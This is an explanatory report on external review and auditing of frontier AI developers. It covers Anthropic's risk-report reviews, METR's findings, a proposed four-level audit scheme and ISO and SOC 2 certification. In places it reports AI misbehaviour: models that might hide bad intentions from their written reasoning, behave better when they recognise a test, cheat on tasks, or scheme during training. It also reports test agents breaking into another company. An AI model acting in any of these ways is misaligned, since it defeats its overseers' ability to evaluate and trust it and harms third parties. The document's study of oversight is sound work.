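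| Reviewer | A third party, with no further conditions | Experts in testing for dangerous abilities, without conflicts of interest, whom the Trust approves |
| Access | Not stated | The whole report, except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require a redaction |
| Publication | Not promised | A public written review, though one that the Trust requests may be private |

Anthropic must arrange an external review whenever the Trust requests one. Without a request, external review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress is running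 at twice its earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and even greater acceleration seems likely. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) can each make that finding alone. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

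The Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, gained most of its influence over these reviews after the rewrite. Version 3.0 required Anthropic only to consult the board and the Trust when it chose reviewers. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice. It can also ask for an external review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not Anthropic has found that a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This helps match experts to topics, but it may mean that nobody outside the company reads the entire argument.

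The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid, so the policy warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Once the review is complete, confidentiality is the only restriction on what the reviewer can publish, so it can include complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the process.

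Reviewers cannot stop Anthropic from proceeding, however, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company may therefore act before the review appears. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

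### METR's first review

METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments before version 3 existed. That assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was practice for duties that the policy might later impose. "Sabotage" here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. The report concluded that this risk was very low, but not fully negligible.

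According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft on August 20, 2025, and the last version on October 26. The exchange took more than twice the 30 days that the policy now envisages. METR saw the unredacted text, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability.

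To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview could easily miss a mistaken answer. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute.

The checklist nonetheless led to an important correction. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to spot bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still act on them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. METR asked for details, which a reader of the public report would not have known to do. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and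 revised parts of the report.

METR called an issue "critical" if it would probably change the main conclusion, and "significant" if it created real doubt about a claim but left the conclusion standing. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the published version lists 3 significant, 9 minor and no critical issues. One significant issue was that Opus 4 might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and behave better than usual. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

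METR judged the redactions small and justified. At its request, Anthropic summarised some of the redacted material about differences between models. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic also checked METR's review before publication. METR reports that Anthropic made no changes, so the check seems to have done no harm, but readers have to trust both organisations on this.

### The 2026 reviews

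Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is less favourable than the previous review. It agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, yet raises two major objections to the report's argument.

METR doubted Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6's goals because the company relied on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests, and because the model had persistently cheated on tasks. METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its staff, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. METR recorded its position as "uncertain" on the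 claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during this review, and some answers revealed problems. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether training tasks might reward power-seeking, and the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. The company had checked those by hand, which substantially reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment that measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they left METR slightly more inclined to expect errors in other experiments.

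The public report had five redactions. METR considered all of them reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside, and it would have labeled another more fully.

METR's agreement with the main conclusion also depended partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR (2026) says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. It was sensible to use that evidence, but the report's own argument therefore gave weaker grounds for the original decision to release. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3, and recommends its review of the earlier one, which covers the text as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what METR thought before Anthropic made changes.

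The most critical review came in May, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers one part of the first report that Anthropic published under version 3. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had no independent warning of this weakness. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

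None of these three reviews appears to have been compulsory. Anthropic had not found that any of the models crossed the research threshold, and the first two reports came before version 3 took effect. The company deserves some credit for inviting criticism it could have avoided, but it could decline outside review next time unless the Trust intervened.

### What each question can reveal

A compliance reviewer would probably have passed the Opus 4.6 report, because Anthropic had promised to write it and did. METR's external review was much closer to an adequacy review, since it assessed whether the report's reasoning was sound, and it found major weaknesses. The extra information from external review matters more under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, because that version leaves more decisions to the company's judgement.

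But reviewers who only read the argument can also miss faults in the safeguards it relies on. Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous use. An outsider who read even a good argument that relied on those filters would have had little chance of discovering the gap, and would have been more likely to find it by checking the filters' records against the company's description.

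The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, welcomes the August one in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) because it reveals alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose, provided that the company has not silently left out the worst of them. An external reviewer who works only from the report cannot rule out such omissions. Version 3.4 promises reviewers the report and probably some answers to questions, but it does not promise access to logs, staff or models. METR obtained more in 2025 by asking, and Anthropic's September 2026 pledge to admit embedded evaluators may eventually make such access routine.

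### The case for version 3 and the criticism

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer has to argue convincingly. On this view, outside experts should judge the argument, because checking safeguards against a list that no longer matches the risks would not protect anyone.

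In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values risk reports for their transparency, but points out that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI hopes that other developers will copy the reports, but worries that they will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

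Mowshowitz is harsher about the change itself, saying in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when they made important decisions. Much of this dispute depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its earlier promises under pressure. If so, the rewrite gave up real protection. Otherwise, it prevented a breach that a compliance reviewer could have documented, which would have clearly shown the public that the company had put competition first. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

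The automatic trigger for external review may also be too narrow. Unless the Trust asks for one, a heavily redacted report on a model just below the research threshold needs no external review, even if the model poses other serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic itself decides when a model crosses the threshold, and it has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July text, a model that speeds up research would not cross the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic defends this by saying that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, but admits that it has been difficult to define. Even if the definition serves that purpose, it may be a poor guide to when the public needs an external review.

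Anthropic could make more use of the compliance review it already promises. Version 3.4 commits the company to keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy departures. A third party could check system records every year to see whether Anthropic has kept this commitment, while other reviewers judge whether the safeguards would be enough if they worked. But the promised review covers only "main procedural commitments", and Anthropic has not said whether this is one of them.

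## The proposed frontier AI audit and its four assurance levels

Anthropic's policy gives questions of compliance and adequacy to different outsiders, but Brundage and colleagues propose a single audit that could cover both. Their January 2026 paper defines frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor would verify Northfield's published sentence by confirming that all twelve dangerous-capability tests ran on N-4 before release. To evaluate Northfield's practices, the auditor would also ask whether those tests are good enough and whether the company acted sensibly on the results.

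Both halves require "deep, secure access to non-public information". An outsider who tests only the public product learns nothing about models a company keeps for its own staff or less restricted versions it supplies to selected customers. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available, and deals mainly with models whose weights are not public.

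Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in the same month to promote such audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to be a regular auditor. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from six developers. Its donors include some current and former employees of frontier AI companies, as well as a firm that works on insuring AI and may benefit if audits become common.

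### Auditing the whole company

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when an auditor examines one part of a company and treats that as enough to judge the overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen.

In *portfolio blindness*, the auditor examines the best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one. Northfield's public version of N-4 might be well controlled while its engineers use an internal version that can change the company's own code. In *configuration drift*, the model stays the same but the settings around it change, for example when Northfield relaxes a filter or lets N-4 browse the web.

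The other two arise from how the parts fit together. N-4 might refuse a harmful request in a single chat but complete the same task when a program splits it into many harmless-looking steps. The paper calls this *non-compositional safety*, because safe components can add up to an unsafe system. A *boundary mismatch* occurs when a company protects its public product well but its trade secrets badly. A thief who copies N-4's weights from a poorly guarded server can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

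To avoid these errors, a lead auditor would, under the proposal, combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large training run that it did not disclose. Evidence about governance, which covers who makes decisions and under what pressure, helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents. For example, a safety report is less reliable if its author had only a day to write it before a launch deadline.

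### The four levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The cost estimates below come from Brundage and colleagues, who consider them highly uncertain.

| Level | Authors' name for it | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
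|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Feasible already |
| AAL-2 | Moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | High assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

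At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system, mainly through an API (a way for software to send requests to a model). The auditor can query several versions, read the model's written reasoning, and switch some safety filters on and off. The company provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor also runs private tests for dangerous abilities and interviews a few key people. An audit at this level can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents that should support it.

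However, an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The auditor would miss deliberate concealment, an undisclosed model, or an ability that only skilled prompting brings out. The conclusion should therefore be narrow. In the paper's example, the auditor reports that three weeks of API testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

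At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and looks at several systems. The company provides samples of training and testing logs, some training data, its safety cases, records of past incidents and of how it allocates computing power, and partial access to the models' internals. The auditor can test models with every safeguard removed. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the model customers use. They also interview staff across the company about how it makes decisions in practice.

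In the areas examined, that is enough to catch carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and policies that staff ignore. The auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 auditor could report that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company had followed its release procedure for a particular model.

An AAL-3 auditor stays for years, with specialists joining as needed. They have full access to every model and may examine any system or decision, question any relevant employee, and read internal messages about safety as staff write them. They use *compute accounting*, which tracks where the company's computing power goes, to look for undisclosed training runs. They also follow major decisions as they happen. A source other than the company must fund the audit.

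This level of access could matter for faults that appear only during training. According to MINT Lab, Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, may emerge partway through training and disappear before the final version. An AAL-2 auditor with a few samples could easily miss them. An AAL-3 auditor still trusts that the monitoring works, that nobody tampered with the hardware before delivery, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The auditor's report might state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size.

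AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to exploit any opportunity to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would have full access and could inspect buildings at short notice. The company's computers would produce tamper-evident logs and cryptographic proof of the software they were running, and inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting stolen models or unaccounted-for computing power. The proposal draws on arms control here, and one intended use is checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. An AAL-4 auditor could confirm that a company had kept to agreed restrictions even if it might have tried to evade them, but would still have to assume that nobody had invented an entirely new method of evasion or broken well-studied cryptography.

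Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. No audit published by December 2026 appears to claim AAL-2, which they had thought achievable by the middle of that year.

### One claim at each level

Suppose Northfield announces at the end of August that its safeguards were active on every deployed version of N-4 from March to August. The safeguards are filters that block requests for help with weapons. The auditor has to check that the filters worked, that Northfield listed every deployed version, and that the filters never lapsed during those six months.

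| Level | Main work | What the auditor could say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Sends harmful requests to each listed version, with the filters on and off | "The filters worked on the four versions we tested in September. We relied on Northfield's word that there were no others, and that the filters had been active since March." |
| AAL-2 | Also samples filter logs and release records, and checks that the tested versions match those in use | "The filters were active in every sample we took from March to August. We cannot exclude a lapse between samples or a version missing from the records." |
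| AAL-3 | Monitors deployments as they run and accounts for computing power | "The filters were active on every version we found, except for two hours on May 9. We found no sign of another version." |
| AAL-4 | Also checks the hardware and tries to defeat the monitoring | "The filters were active on every version, except for two hours on May 9. We would very probably have detected a version that Northfield tried to hide." |

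The value of an AAL-2 conclusion depends heavily on the sample. If the filters on one version failed for 10 days of a 30-day month, an auditor who checked that version's logs for one random day would have a one-in-three chance of noticing, and one who checked three different random days would have about a 72% chance. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted eleven months, so even a small sample of the right records might have revealed it. An AAL-1 auditor would have found it only by happening to test the affected traffic.

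Compute accounting helps less with this claim than with claims about training, because a large training run takes a lot of computing power and switching off a filter takes almost none. An AAL-3 auditor could therefore miss a small unfiltered copy if Northfield hid it well. Northfield also could not hire an auditor in September and get an AAL-3 conclusion about March, because the monitoring would have had to be running in March.

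### Two meanings of "limited assurance"

The name of AAL-1 is easy to misread. An accountant who gives limited assurance under ISAE 3000 must follow up any sign that the statement may be materially wrong, but the description of AAL-1 includes no such duty. An auditor with three weeks and API access might be unable to fulfil it.

The scales also measure different things. An accountant with good access to the logs might need only a few weeks to give reasonable assurance (the higher of the two professional levels) that Northfield ran twelve tests on N-4. But AALs reflect how well an audit supports conclusions about the company as a whole, so the same work might rank no higher than AAL-1. A hospital group that sees "limited assurance" on a report about Northfield should find out which scale the auditor used before deciding how much to rely on the report.

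### When findings expire

An auditor who examined N-4 in March may know little about the system that customers use in June. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. It should also list the changes that would require a new examination. If Northfield relaxed a filter, its certificate would be suspended or downgraded until the auditor re-examined the system. Another option is a fixed expiry date.

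The proposal bases the timing of checks on how quickly things change. Governance and safety culture would get a thorough review once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review, and automated monitoring would track the settings and behaviour of live systems. The event-based reviews would fill a gap in Homewood and colleagues' three packages.

Deciding which changes matter is harder. A financial auditor can compare an error with a company's profits, but nobody has agreed on a comparable measure for a change in a model's behaviour. If a company constantly updates its products, a strict rule could suspend its certificates every week, while a loose one would let old findings stand for what is effectively a new system. At AAL-1, the auditor would also have to rely on the company to report its own changes.

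### Who may audit, and who checks the auditors

Under the proposal, a lead auditor would hire specialists in fields such as biology and computer security but take responsibility for the whole report. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Other team members would only have to disclose theirs, because so many experts hold shares in frontier developers that banning all shareholders might leave too few qualified people.

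An accreditation programme would test individuals on AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and offer further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. Firms could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. Unaccredited people could still do technical work in a limited role, which would let academic researchers help while they train.

Accreditation means little if nobody removes bad auditors, so Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This non-profit would set standards, subject to final government approval. It could inspect audits, perhaps by having a second team repeat one with the same access, and could withdraw credentials or impose fines. To prevent capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several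 governments could have the power to appoint and dismiss members.

California has begun work on parts of this. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the governor signed laws in September to set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

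### How this audit differs from a compliance review

A compliance reviewer judges Northfield against Northfield's own framework. The proposed audit includes that check but also judges the company against laws, industry practice and, where nothing else exists, expert standards. Suppose the framework contains no rule about users who become emotionally dependent on N-4. A compliance reviewer would have nothing to examine, but an auditor would still have to consider the problem, because the proposed audit covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms that arise from interactions between people and AI systems. According to the proposal, company policies cover this last category only partly, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York omit it.

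The most demanding review package from Homewood and colleagues uses records, interviews and technical tests much like those of AAL-2, so one team could gather evidence for both. An auditor can often establish from records whether Northfield ran a promised test, but judging whether its tests were good enough is less certain because experts still dispute the standards. The auditor should therefore report on compliance and risk separately, so that readers don't take a clean compliance record as evidence that the risk judgement is sound.

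Legislators face the same choice. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compared an Illinois bill with a draft federal one. Under the Illinois bill, auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Under the federal draft, they would also judge whether the company's measures are adequate. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, which is now law, even though the bill's audits cover only part of what Brundage and colleagues propose.

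### AVERI's pilot with Google

AVERI's first published pilot, in August 2026, addressed an obstacle to access. An evaluator who sends confidential test questions through a developer's API reveals them to the developer, which could then train its models on them. But developers rarely hand over a model's weights.

In the solution MINT Lab describes, AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run. Encrypted questions and model weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents private and can show which code it is running. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered questions from an unused part of a safety test that MLCommons, an industry group, maintains. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score. AVERI took no payment. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation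 with its own questions.

The protection was incomplete because AVERI still had to trust Google, the company it was testing, at two points. Google kept some of its code private, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran, and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. The extra computing overhead was probably under 5%, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of work.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls the pilot the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The description is generous because Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been generally available for 13 months, so it probably fell outside the definition of frontier AI that Brundage and colleagues use. The pilot still improved on a 2024 demonstration, which used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of test data. It showed that an evaluator can test a commercial model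 without revealing the questions. It was not an audit of Google, because AVERI did not examine the company's governance, hardware or other systems.

Written standards have advanced more slowly. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that covers their independence, access and required disclosures. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" detailed enough for auditors to follow, including rules for when they may see information about training. AVERI does not appear to have published a finished gold standard by December 2026.

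### Criticism of the proposal

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted set of criteria is specific enough for these audits. They suggest setting stable goals while letting auditors update their methods, because a fixed checklist would soon be out of date and companies would learn to satisfy it without reducing risk. This approach seems right for the long term, but it leaves today's auditors with a lot of discretion.

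The science of testing is also weak. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Systems have more sources of variation than single models, and many interacting systems have more still. An audit of a whole company therefore requires measurements that nobody yet makes well, but narrowing its scope leads to abstraction errors. Auditors can partly avoid the problem by checking logs and decisions, which are easier to verify, but they cannot use logs to establish that a model would behave safely in untested situations.

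The four numbers may also make the levels seem more precise than they are. Each level combines a duration, a kind of access and a set of methods, but a real audit can mix features of different levels. Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report at AAL-1. METR saw the unredacted argument, which is typical of AAL-2, but interviewed only one employee before publishing. Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary and want every report to state its scope and exclusions. Those details let readers judge the work directly, which customers can't do from an advertisement with only the label "AAL-2".

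Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of revenue, plus staff time. The cost would be a greater burden for smaller companies, and more funding alone would not quickly increase the number of qualified auditors. The proposal includes training academics and automating routine checks. It also includes carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small audit firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

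A larger market could make auditors less strict. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could switch to a more compliant agency. He is criticizing a plan for government-licensed verification bodies whose clients would gain some protection from lawsuits, not the AALs, but the same pressure would affect any auditor whom a developer can replace. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment methods that don't make auditors depend on the developers they audit. According to MINT Lab, Brundage has since suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that lets companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

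Even an honest and competent auditor may have little effect if the company can ignore the findings. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will favour audited developers, and they suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for health care or defence. Such pressure would not affect a developer that sells nothing to those buyers or uses its most dangerous model only in-house.

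## ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports held by AI developers

Business customers have already persuaded AI developers to buy some outside assurance, but it is narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. A hospital group that plans to send patient records to a model may ask the developer for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, both of which cover information security. It can also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023 for how organisations manage AI. CEPA, a think tank, calls this standard "AI's first global trust mark". ISO and the IEC, two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, write the ISO/IEC standards, and the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, sets the rules for SOC 2.

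### What the leading developers hold

The table relies on the companies' own statements in OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, an Anthropic help page, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* and its separate list for Gemini products, Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?* and xAI's *Security*.

| Developer | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Type II | ISO 27001 and SOC 2: the API and business versions of ChatGPT. ISO 42001: consumer and business products and models |
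| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Types I and II | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, type not given | Gemini for Google Cloud. ISO 42001 also covers the Gemini app, Workspace and Google Cloud Platform |
| Mistral | Yes | Not listed | Type II | Not given |
| xAI | Not listed | Not listed | Type II | Not given; customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see more |

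The products covered by a company's certificates and reports can differ from one standard to another. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists Codex, its coding assistant, as in scope for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a related privacy standard, but ChatGPT Business for only two of the three. The list includes products for businesses and governments but no consumer version of ChatGPT.

Other large companies hold ISO 42001 certificates for particular parts of their AI work. IBM is certified for its Granite language models, and Microsoft for the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry and for Security Copilot. Meta advertises an ISO 27001 certificate for Horizon managed services, which businesses use to manage headsets, so it does not cover Meta's AI models.

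A company can also refer to a standard without being audited or certified against it. In its safety framework, xAI (2025) says that it "references" ISO 42001 along with other standards and industry practices.

### How a company earns an ISO certificate

ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are standards for *management systems*, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work. A company first writes a scope statement that defines which activities the certificate will cover. If Northfield chose "the development and operation of N-4 for business customers", the certificate would not cover an unreleased model that only its engineers use, even if that model were far more dangerous.

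Northfield then assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs. According to Openlayer, a company that sells AI testing software, ISO 42001 has mandatory requirements in clauses 4 to 10 and an annex of 38 controls in nine categories. Google Cloud says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so Northfield does not have to adopt every control in the annex, but it must justify its choices in a document called a Statement of Applicability.

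An outside certification body audits the result in two stages. In stage one, its auditors mainly read documents and judge whether Northfield is ready for a full audit. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the system operates as the documents describe. They might pick several recent changes to N-4 and ask for the risk assessment that Northfield's rules require for each. Northfield must fix any major nonconformity (a serious failure to meet a requirement) before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan for a fix.

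An ISO certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body does a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and repeats the full assessment before renewal. For example, an ISO 27001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google runs from May 2024 to May 2027, subject to surveillance audits.

Private firms, not ISO, audit companies and issue ISO certificates, and national accreditation bodies check whether those firms are competent and impartial. Anthropic obtained its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, a firm accredited by the American body ANAB (Anthropic 2025). CEPA reports that the UK Accreditation Service did not accredit its first certification body for ISO 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI), until January 2026.

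Auditors' competence is harder to establish in AI because few auditors have examined AI developers before. In July 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this new market needs specific criteria for auditors' competence. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the difficulties that the standard addresses. Schellman certified Anthropic six months before the standard was published, so its first audit of the company could not have followed the final version.

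### What a SOC 2 report adds

A SOC 2 examination produces a report with an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue the report. The firm judges a company's controls against up to five categories of criteria: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). Its opinion gives reasonable assurance, as defined earlier. OpenAI's report covers every category except processing integrity.

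A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose Northfield promises to close the accounts of departing employees within 24 hours. For a Type I report dated June 30, the accountant would check that Northfield had a suitable procedure in place that day. For a Type II report covering the preceding year, the accountant would also take a sample of employees who left and compare each person's last working day with the time Northfield closed their account.

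If Northfield closed 2 of 25 sampled accounts late, the Type II report would list both exceptions. The overall opinion could still be clean if other controls made up for the failure, so a customer needs to read the test results as well as the opinion. A "SOC 2" badge on a website doesn't show the exceptions or how Northfield responded to them.

Most members of the public never see those results. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, customers with accounts can read its latest Type II report, while anyone can view its ISO 27001 certificate. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page on a site that tracks suppliers' credentials, says that access to the SOC 2 report requires a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI also publishes a SOC 3 report. A SOC 3 report is a version for general readers that gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests.

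The latest available report can also be out of date. OpenAI moved from six-month to twelve-month reporting periods, so its report for January to June 2025 was followed by one for July 2025 to June 2026. A customer who asked for the latest report in June 2026 would apparently have received evidence that was a year old. Companies often cover such gaps with a letter in which management says that nothing important has changed, but this is a first-party claim.

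A SOC 2 report could help a developer meet some promises in its safety framework. In a comparison of 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI promised regular third-party audits of security controls for "High" models, to check compliance with relevant standards and robustness against identified threats. A Type II report is good evidence of compliance with the standards, but it might not show whether a skilled foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights. The report may also not cover the servers used to train a new model, since OpenAI describes the examined infrastructure as the part that supports its API and business products. Anthropic's framework at the time recommended sampling controls to see whether they worked, much as a Type II examination does, alongside tests by expert attackers, who could find a weakness that no control on the accountant's list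 was meant to address.

### Why a valid certificate can coexist with a dangerous model

StackPosture recorded an ISO 42001 certification on OpenAI's trust portal on June 10, 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still listed ISO 42001 among its accreditations in October.

According to CEPA, ISO 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. OpenAI could point to its Safety Advisory Group, its published reasons for treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the revision of its safety framework that it began after the breach. An auditor could accept these as evidence of a working management system, even though the agents had attacked another company.

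The standard sets no limit on a model's hacking ability or its likelihood of escaping from a test. The company decides what level of AI risk it will accept, and the auditor mainly checks that it made and applied that decision through a proper process. Certification is therefore closer to a compliance review than to an adequacy review, although the criteria come partly from an international standard.

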